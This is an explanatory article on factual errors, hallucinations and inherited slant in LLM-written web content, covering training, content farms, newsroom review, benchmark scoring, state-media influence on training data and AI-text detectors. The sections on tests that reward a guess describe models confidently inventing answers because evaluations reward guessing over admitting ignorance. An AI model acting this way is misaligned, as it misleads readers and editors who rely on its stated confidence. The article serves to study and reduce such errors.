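# Factual errors and inherited bias in web content written by language models, and human review before publication

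## What language models publish on the web and where human review comes in

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, which enables it to write. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, made LLMs familiar, and they now write a large share of the new articles, product descriptions and posts on the web. Text is "generated" when an LLM wrote all or most of it, and "AI-assisted" when a person wrote it and an LLM revised it. Much generated text is accurate, but some contains false statements, and some favors a person, a group or an opinion without containing anything false. A common remedy is human review before publication, in which a person reads the text and can change or reject it.

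### How a model learns to write

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual tokens slightly more likely. In the 2026 system card released with its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text produced by other models) as training data. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, whether or not the text is true. *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of fact-checking research, notes that models take in inaccuracies and fiction along with everything else and have no explicit mechanism for telling them from fact.

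A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models complete "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, gave George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

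That further training usually includes human ratings. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, so raters can contribute even if they would give the same answer different scores. Human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, so developers use a limited number of them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would choose. They then adjust the LLM until its answers score well with the reward model.

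A rater who picks the clearer of two paragraphs about a medieval treaty may never check the facts, and if the raters share a taste or an opinion, the reward model can learn that preference too. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. Developers also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a program can mark the result, but a news summary or a sofa description has no set answer to check against.

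### From prompt to published page

A person or a script gives the model a prompt, which contains an instruction and any accompanying material. The model writes a draft, and may search the web or read documents the user attached before or while it writes. Without such a lookup, it has only the prompt and its training, which stops at a certain date (June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1). A person or a piece of software may check the draft before a person or a script publishes it, but a page can go online without any lookup or check.

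Cleveland.com, which shares a newsroom with the *Plain Dealer* newspaper, involves people at several stages before it publishes an AI-written article. According to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026), reporters gather the facts and give their notes to an "AI rewrite specialist", who turns them into an article with an in-house version of ChatGPT. The specialist and the reporter each verify the draft, paying most attention to quotations because the newsroom has found that the model gets those wrong most often. The editor in charge says that reporters produce as many stories as before and have gained an extra day in the field.

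Many other sites publish text from language models that nobody has read first. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) keep a list of such sites in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. One sign they look for is a chatbot's error message in a published article, which anyone who read the page before publication would have removed.

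### Who publishes, and why volume pays

Articles written by language models appear in newspapers, magazines, company blogs and, increasingly, on sites that exist to carry advertisements. NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, many of them publishing dozens of articles a day, and was adding 300 to 500 a month. These sites often earn money from automated advertising systems, which place ads without regard to a site's quality. Each additional article costs almost nothing to generate and provides another page for ads. NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its test is fairly strict. It counts a site only if the site does not disclose its use of AI and appears to be written by people. Totals depend heavily on who is counting and how. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reported more than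 15,000 in French alone.

Well-known news sites also publish articles written with language models. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, found that the business site Quartz had at least 52 articles under a single byline on one day in October, and that most of the site's content was rewritten from other outlets' reporting. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites to turn them into what Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, call AI-powered content mills. The company was in effect buying names that readers and search engines already trusted. Most of its readers seemed to arrive from Google, whose news service often put the acquired titles at the top of the page.

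Manufacturers, shops and individual sellers on large marketplaces publish product descriptions. Unlike content farms, they make their money from the sale, and the text only has to help a shopper find and choose the item. A seller with ten thousand items needs ten thousand descriptions, and few sellers would pay a writer for each. The seller usually knows, or could find out, basic facts such as whether a sofa is leather, and so could check the text in a way that a content farm can't.

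Posts are short texts on social networks and forums. They are written by individuals, businesses, public agencies (such as a weather service warning of a storm) and automated accounts. Posting more brings attention or influence because it raises the chance that one post will spread. Most posts have no editor, so the person who publishes a post is the last one who can catch a mistake before it appears.

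### Errors, inventions and slants

A factual error is a statement that the best available evidence contradicts. For example, in October 2025 a content farm named News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the rapper Bad Bunny's halftime show. NewsGuard pointed out that Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl.

A hallucination is a specific claim, quotation or reference that the model made up and that no source supports. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed. Hallucinations overlap with other factual errors, and researchers draw the line in different places. The same taxonomy also counts as a hallucination a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the original article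 says the regulator approved it. *HAD* (2025) separates contradicting a known fact from fabricating something unverifiable, while Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies the word to any plausible output that is inaccurate. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across hallucination tests partly means comparing definitions, so it makes sense to check what each published "hallucination rate" counted before comparing them.

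The narrow sense is more useful to anyone checking a draft. An editor can correct the Ebola summary by opening the article. Because no page disproves the Parisian Tiger, the editor has to search for evidence of it, find none, and decide how much that absence proves.

An inherited error is a false statement that the model repeats because it was common in the training data or appeared on a page the model consulted. Shao describes a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, cited an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees" powering computers as fact. A person who checks an inherited error by searching for it may well find the page it came from and take that as confirmation.

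Failed verification is a term from Wikipedia. The claim carries a citation to a real source, but the source does not contain the claim: an article says that a town's population fell by 14% and cites a census page that gives only the current total. The figure might even be right. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an account by an organisation that brings university classes into editing the encyclopedia, reports that chatbots frequently produce such citations. They are awkward to catch because they look like evidence of care, and only a reader who opens the source will notice. (If the source itself does not exist, the reference is a hallucination.)

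Inherited bias, or slant, is a systematic tilt in whom or what a text favours, omits or stereotypes, which the model has picked up from its training data or from human ratings. Suppose an LLM writes short profiles of newly appointed hospital directors, and one reads, "Dr Berg, a mother of two, takes over the hospital in May." If the model tends to mention male directors' surgical careers and female directors' children, the profile is slanted even if every word is true. A fact-checker will pass it, and an editor who sees only this profile can't detect the pattern, which becomes visible only when someone compares a few dozen profiles.

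### Where a text can be checked

The easiest check is to ask the model whether its draft is right. *GhostCite* (2026) tested a skill this requires by asking 13 models, with web search switched on, to judge the same 100 bibliographic references, half of them valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The best, ERNIE, reached 56%. It flagged all 50 invalid references, so its catch rate, the share of the errors present that a check finds, was 100%, but it also flagged 44 of the 50 valid ones. Models have improved since that test, but a check that flags nearly everything is of little use to an editor, even if its catch rate is high.

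Automatic fact-checkers can instead compare the claims in a draft with sources and flag those they find unsupported. One such tool, SemanticCite, reads the cited text and sorts each citation as supported, partially supported, unsupported or uncertain, with 84% weighted accuracy, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Tools of this kind have to open the source, so they fail silently when the model has invented the web address. For these cases, the paper offers a simpler program that tests whether the address works or has ever appeared in a web archive.

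An AI-text detector estimates whether an LLM wrote a text, not whether the text is true. It can still help people find text that needs checking. Wiki Education runs its participants' edits through a detector called Pangram because flagged text is likely to fail verification. It then asks participants to show where the source supports each claim in the flagged text. The organisation says it has no good way to assess how much generated text the detector misses.

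A reporter who sat through the council meeting can spot a wrong vote count at a glance. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) describes newsrooms that use AI on more than 200 stories a day, with a person checking every one. Trattner argues that checking takes little effort for whoever did the reporting. Someone who only typed a prompt must research the subject from the beginning, which is the work the LLM was supposed to save.

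An editor doesn't have the reporter's notes, but reads the piece for the first time and has the authority to hold it back. Editors also read many texts in a row, so they are more likely than the writer to notice a slant.

Readers are the last check. They can complain, post a correction or, on Wikipedia, edit the page. This sometimes has a large effect. Brown Brothers Media stopped publishing after Harrison Dupré and Christian exposed its methods in the magazine *Futurism*. But readers can act only after publication, when an error may already have spread. A content farm named CitizenWatchReport claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. According to NewsGuard, Russian state media repeated the claim, and it then reached large social media accounts in the United States. A correction on the original page would have reached few of the people who saw the claim on social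 media.

### Review and signature

In its July guidelines on the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2026) defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, with fact-checking as the minimum. The definition excludes spell-checking, automated checks, the mere existence of an editorial policy, and quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the earlier review no longer counts.

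If nobody examines the text, human review is only a sign-off, such as a byline, a click on "approve" or a note at the foot of the page. Readers can seldom tell the difference. Oremus and Nover (2026) quote the note under the Cleveland newsroom's AI-drafted articles, which says that staff have reviewed them. CJR's account suggests that this is true, but the same note could appear under an article that somebody had only glanced at. The number of articles published is sometimes a better clue. The 52 Quartz articles, spread over an eight-hour day, leave about nine minutes each for finding the story, prompting the model, doing any checking and publishing the result. Even with enough time, a reviewer may fall into over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's output when their own check would have shown it to be wrong.

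Few newsrooms, encyclopedias or shops that publish generated text can tell from their own records what each of their checks catches, or how reliably. The editor who oversees the Cleveland desk told CJR that errors do come up and that none has reached publication. She may be right, but an editor can count only the errors that somebody noticed. To measure a catch rate, someone has to know how many errors the draft contained, either by planting them or by checking every claim in the text afterward.

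## How errors and slants pass from training data into generated text

The way an error got into a draft largely determines how hard it is to catch. A reviewer who knows where errors come from can focus on the claims that need checking.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. When they asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

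Many facts follow patterns that a model can learn, as spelling does, but birthdays don't. A person's name or job doesn't narrow down the date, so a model can get it right only if the date was in the training data, or by luck. To estimate how many birthdays are missing from the data, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the "singletons", statements about someone whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data. The singletons' share of all birthday statements is roughly the chance that the next birthday question will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the data. This is because removing a random statement leaves the data without that person's birthday exactly when the statement was a singleton, so the chance of this equals the singletons' share.

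Suppose the data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are singletons, meaning they give a birthday that appears only once. Many of these come from obituaries. Einstein's birthday might account for thousands of the other 80 million. The singleton rate is 20%. A model that writes about birthdays in the same proportions as people do will, about one time in five, write about someone whose birthday it has never processed. It has 365 dates to choose from and 364 of them are wrong, so about 19.9% of its birthday statements will be false.

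The theorem itself is a little weaker than this. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, N is the number of statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequencies in the text it learned from. With the numbers above, the second term takes off about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million statements the third term grows to nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the singleton rate, so in this setting the rate is close to the truth as well as a lower limit.

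The model doesn't write "I don't know" because its training text contains few admissions of ignorance to imitate. People who mention a birthday in print usually know it. Pretraining also pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, because a model whose probabilities were too high or too low could predict better by rescaling them.

Birthdays are a special case of a more general argument. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting true statements from false ones, less some small corrections. The statements to be sorted are half true and half random falsehoods of the same kind, and a statement counts as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Where no pattern separates true from false, sorting does no better than chance, and nearly everything the model writes on the subject will be wrong. Other errors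 occur because the model is bad at a task. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out letter by letter before it answers, correctly found one.

The proof covers only models straight out of pretraining. It assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that the training data contain no errors; real data do contain errors, which makes the situation worse. The proof does not show that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not account for prompts or admissions of ignorance. *Innovation* (2026), which develops the theory further, points out that one form of that earlier bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough, unless one makes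 a further assumption about the probabilities. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which facts are risky than to how often a particular product gets them wrong.

*New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a study in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated when the questions were about science with a broad, established consensus.

A reviewer needs a rough idea of how often each fact has appeared in print, because models are reliable on common facts, such as the date of the French Revolution, but not on rare ones, such as the year a village choir was founded or a councillor's middle name, however confidently the draft states them. Asking the model the same question several times in separate chats also helps, since an invented answer tends to change, as it did with Kalai's birthday.

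### Tests that reward a guess

Training after the pretraining stage could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare their models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, guessing scores 30 points on average and abstaining scores none. Even if the model guesses 100 unknown birthdays at random, it scores about 0.27 points on average, more than it would by abstaining, while producing more than 99 false dates.

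Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, can give some, but its scoring guide may still rank such an admission below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. The model with a 30% chance of being right would lose an average of 1.8 points per answer, so it would do better to abstain.

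Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, adds that the later stage of training destroys calibration. For example, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. The argument identifies an incentive to guess but does not measure how much of the guessing comes from it.

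How often models guess varies widely. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, subtracts points for wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or none. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is also 4%.

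A model can have a high hallucination rate on this test and still make few false statements, because it knows so much. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67. That implies it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would get a perfect score of zero.

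Comparisons over time also need care. At its launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, against 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's models have got worse. But the gap between 4% and 59% among leading models suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train and configure the models.

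Reviewers can't rely on confident wording to tell whether a claim is correct. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* points out that obvious hallucinations are easy to catch, but plausible citations and mostly correct summaries slip past. It is more useful to know which model wrote the draft, at which setting, and whether the prompt allowed it to leave gaps. A script that requires a founding year for each of 500 companies will probably get a year for every one, even if some are wrong.

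### Falsehoods that many people repeat

Models repeat popular myths because they have processed the claims too often in training. Pretraining rewards the most likely continuation, which is wrong when most people who write about a subject get it wrong.

TruthfulQA, built by Lin, Hilton and Evans in 2021, is the best-known test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It has 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, written so that some people would answer them falsely because of a misconception. One asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that it can help. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which was surprising at the time because larger models did better on almost everything else. This may be because larger models are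 better at reproducing what people write, including myths.

Later training has changed this considerably. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the pretrained model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it did much better after training with human ratings. Kalai and colleagues also count common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that this later stage reduces. TruthfulQA is now of little use for evaluating new models, because its questions have been on the web for five years and have very likely entered the training data.

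Raters can mark down only the myths they recognise, however. A false story about the origin of a town's name, repeated on every local tourism page, is unlikely to reach a rater who knows the real origin. Asking the model several times doesn't help, because it will give the same wrong answer every time, and the number of pages that agree with the draft is almost no evidence that it is correct. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to know the subject or check a source that did not copy the claim, such as a medical guideline or the town's archive.

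### Slant from the people who write the web

Language models learn most from the people and languages that publish the most text. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, note that most training text is English and much of it American, so models are poorly equipped to handle the nuances of other cultures.

Governments are among the publishers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web pages for training models, for articles from news outlets that a state owns, runs or heavily influences. In the English part these made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. Within that small group, the share from outlets whose editors answer to the government rose from 39% to 93%. The sharp rise since late 2024 came mostly from independent outlets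 blocking the programs that collect web pages, while controlled outlets largely left theirs open. (Li and colleagues apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

State media matter much more in smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the collection and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, mostly from controlled outlets. In Norwegian Nynorsk the share is 7.7%, all of it from independent public media, so a high share does not by itself indicate propaganda. State restrictions on speech also affect the data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, explains why its developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training text. Russian law now effectively makes it a crime to depart in public from the official position on LGBT rights, so the Russian pages that remain on the subject tend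 to give one side.

A model can also exaggerate a pattern that it learned accurately. Suppose 70% of the training sentences about surgeons use "he" and 30% use "she". A calibrated model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If the software always picks the most likely word, it always writes "he". Many systems instead pick at random according to the probabilities, often after sharpening them with a temperature setting, T, below 1. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.09, so after rescaling, "he" appears about 84% of the time. This exaggeration can happen without anyone being prejudiced, and it may contribute to the slants that audits have measured in generated news.

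### Experiments that trace slant to data

Researchers have tested whether slant comes from the training data by changing the data and measuring the effect on the model. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues continued the pretraining of small models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts, and the models' answers to a political questionnaire moved in the expected direction. The change also affected the models' performance when they were turned into hate speech detectors. The left-leaning versions were better at spotting attacks on minorities, and the right-leaning ones were better at spotting attacks on white people and men.

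*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough evidence so far. The researchers gathered about 730,000 Chinese articles that the government scripted or that a study app for Xi Jinping's ideas distributed. They then searched CulturaX, another open training collection, for long stretches of the same wording. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the collection's Chinese documents and 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of this wording reached the collection through copies elsewhere on the web.

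The central experiment used Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data. Waight and colleagues continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original's nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it is a democracy. The random web pages pushed the answers the same way, though less strongly, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general and not from the state's scripts.

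The rest of the study examines commercial models. These could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions unrelated to China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models favoured the government more in the local language where the press was less free.

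That last result is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies, taken alone, has other possible explanations. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers' account for a general audience in Good Authority, cautions that the same articles may have a smaller effect in ordinary pretraining than in the Llama experiment, because text that a model processes last tends to influence it more. In response to the objection that the models in the published work were out of date, it reports that the team reran its analyses on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and found the same pattern.

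Later training can reduce a slant, or add another through the opinions of the raters developers choose. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models with US opinion polls and found that models trained with human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and affluent respondents. Chen and colleagues, as summarised by Li and colleagues, found that even a small number of ideologically slanted examples at this stage can shift a model's positions, including on other topics. Governments may also influence a model's slant. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* found differences between Chinese and other models that market conditions and technical constraints could not fully explain, though this kind of comparison can't prove that regulation was the cause.

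To notice a slant, a reviewer needs something to compare the text with. Li and colleagues quote Russian state media writing that Crimea "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian state media writing that Russia "annexed" it. Unless an editor knows both phrases, they will probably read past either one, since both refer to the same event in 2014 and neither looks like an error. Reviewers can get a comparison by running the same prompt in a second language, or by swapping the names or parties and seeing what else changes.

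### Bad sources consulted while writing

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant pages and adds them to the prompt before the model writes. This helps greatly with rare facts, but the draft can repeat errors in those pages. Google's AI Overview repeated the April Fool's story about microscopic bees from a real page because nothing in the process recognised the story as a joke.

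Propaganda can enter in the same way. Li and colleagues put 720 questions about 251 disputed territories to four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, and varied what the models could look up. Consulting Wikipedia improved the answers in seven of eight set-ups. Consulting state media made them worse in eight of sixteen set-ups and better in two. However, the answers were scored against Wikipedia, so models that had just read it had an advantage.

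Li and colleagues also checked whether a model gave the same answer in different languages, which requires no reference answer. The answers agreed more often when the model could consult state media from all the claimants than when it could consult only outlets from the country whose language the question was in. The pooled media also moved the answers furthest from Wikipedia's, so mixing partisan sources made the models more consistent but not more accurate by this measure. A third score, which does rely on Wikipedia, compares how well the answers match Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory and in the other claimants' languages. That gap was widest when a model read only one country's outlets, in their English articles for foreign readers.

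The check that catches failed verification misses these errors, because the cited page does contain the claim. A reviewer who opens the page will accept the claim, and so will an automatic fact-checker that compares a draft with its sources. The reviewer has to judge the page itself by looking at its date (1 April, for instance), who pays for the site, and whether it publishes satire. Someone who knows the subject would question a claim about bees inside a computer without checking any of that, but an invented, ordinary product recall on a spoof site is much harder to spot.

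### Generated pages as sources and training data

Models generate a growing number of web pages, and they also search the web and learn from it, so one model could repeat another's mistakes. *New sources of inaccuracy?* calls this a "possibly degenerative" loop.

Parts of the loop are well established. Generated falsehoods spread beyond the sites that published them, as the invented hotel bill of the two US senators did. Widely copied wording ends up in training collections, as the Chinese state scripts did, although people wrote those. There is also some evidence that language models prefer text written by language models to text written by people. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Laurito and others that found this preference consistently, and it could matter when a model chooses among search results.

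The most extreme fear is "model collapse", but a general collapse looks unlikely for now because models have kept improving as generated pages have multiplied. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before, quality declines, and unusual material disappears first. But they replaced the human text at each step. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that the decline does not occur if the generated text is added to the original human text, which is closer to what happens on the web. Developers also filter what they collect and add some synthetic text on purpose.

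If a language model invents a birthday and it appears on only one page, a later model may not even learn it. Once thirty sites have copied the page, later models will tend to repeat the date without qualification, as they do old myths. Each step is plausible, and most have happened separately. There is much less evidence of a particular invented fact passing from one model's draft into training data and then into another model's answer.

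Sources that look independent may all go back to one draft, so it helps reviewers to find out where a claim first appeared. If the earliest page for a claim about a 1931 event dates from last spring, an earlier source is missing. A page that a web archive saved before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is very unlikely to have come from a chatbot, and it is better evidence for an obscure date than thirty recent pages that agree.

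## How much of the web is AI-written, and a test of whether it is less accurate

Web pages rarely include a reliable record of who or what wrote them, so researchers estimate how common AI text is by running samples of pages through AI-text detectors. Their estimates range from 9% to 50%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### What detectors measure

Most commercial detectors are classifiers trained to tell text by people from text by language models. Pangram, which appears in almost every study below, splits a document into segments, scores each one and combines the scores into a label such as "human-written", "mixed" or "AI-generated". The company also offers a smaller open version that researchers can run themselves.

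Binoculars, an open method, needs no labelled examples. It uses a pair of language models to measure how unpredictable a text's words are, since generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing. Text on some subjects is harder to predict, so Binoculars divides this figure by a baseline, roughly how unpredictable a model's own words would be in the same place. A low ratio suggests that a model wrote the text.

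Both methods respond to wording, not facts. Changing "founded in 1887" to "founded in 1878" will hardly move the score, because either year fits the sentence equally well. A flag also doesn't mean that anything is made up. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, describe an article in the *Calexico Chronicle* that Pangram labelled human-written, apart from one quotation. They think the person quoted probably had a chatbot write the statement. Even if the detector is right, the reporter may have quoted the statement exactly as received.

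### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors do best on text that is entirely human or entirely generated. For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the marketing firm Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT's release, and the detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% as AI-written. The firm then had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each, and the detectors missed 2% or fewer on average.

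Text that mixes human and AI writing is much harder to classify. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on research abstracts that people wrote and a language model then lightly edited. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of these, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on whether light editing by a model makes a person's text AI-written. The detectors also missed more than 96% of AI rewrites that had been run through "humanization" software, which disguises generated text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives on essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counts. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident ones.

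AI-text detectors can also raise more false alarms on ordinary web pages than in standard tests. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, set Pangram's open model to flag 1% of human text in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them. Pangram's commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period. The open model also missed more than a quarter of fully generated English text and nearly two thirds of generated text in other languages.

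If researchers know both error rates, they can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 English pages are AI-written. The open model detects 72.5% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones, so it would flag about 73 of the 100 AI-written pages and about 40 of the 900 human-written pages. The total of 113 is close to the true figure of 100, but more than a third of the flagged pages are human-written. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to estimate how common AI text is but too unreliable to justify accusing one author. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

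### Why the estimates differ

Visokay and colleagues, Graphite, and the Pew Research Center (a US polling organisation) all took their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves a large part of the public web about once a month. Pew's study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled English-language pages by the date the Internet Archive first saved them. Russell and colleagues collected articles directly from newspapers' websites.

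| Study | Texts counted | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
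| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English-language websites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI-written | Early 2026 | 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% |

All these figures can include text that a person wrote and a language model edited. Graphite requires a larger share of AI-generated or AI-assisted text before it counts an article. When it uses Pangram, for example, that share must exceed the human-written share.

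The age of the pages sampled affects the estimate most, because much of the web predates ChatGPT. In Pew's crawl, leaving out the older pages raises the share from 10% to 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its method, so the 35% describes dated pages, not all new pages. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' 35% is partly coincidence, because Pew's figure covers almost four years of dated pages, while theirs covers the sites that appeared in a single month.

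Graphite's figure is higher partly because of the kind of page it covers. The firm counted only pages of at least 100 words with a publication date and article markup, hidden code that identifies a page as an article to search engines. Sites that want search traffic, including content farms, have the most reason to add this markup. Graphite also found that the AI-written share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the share across all pages sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Both findings can be right, because if half of new articles are AI-written and old pages gradually drop out of the crawls, the share among all pages keeps rising towards half even if the share among new articles stays constant. The faster growth is harder to explain this way and may come from pages that aren't articles, such as shop and company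 pages.

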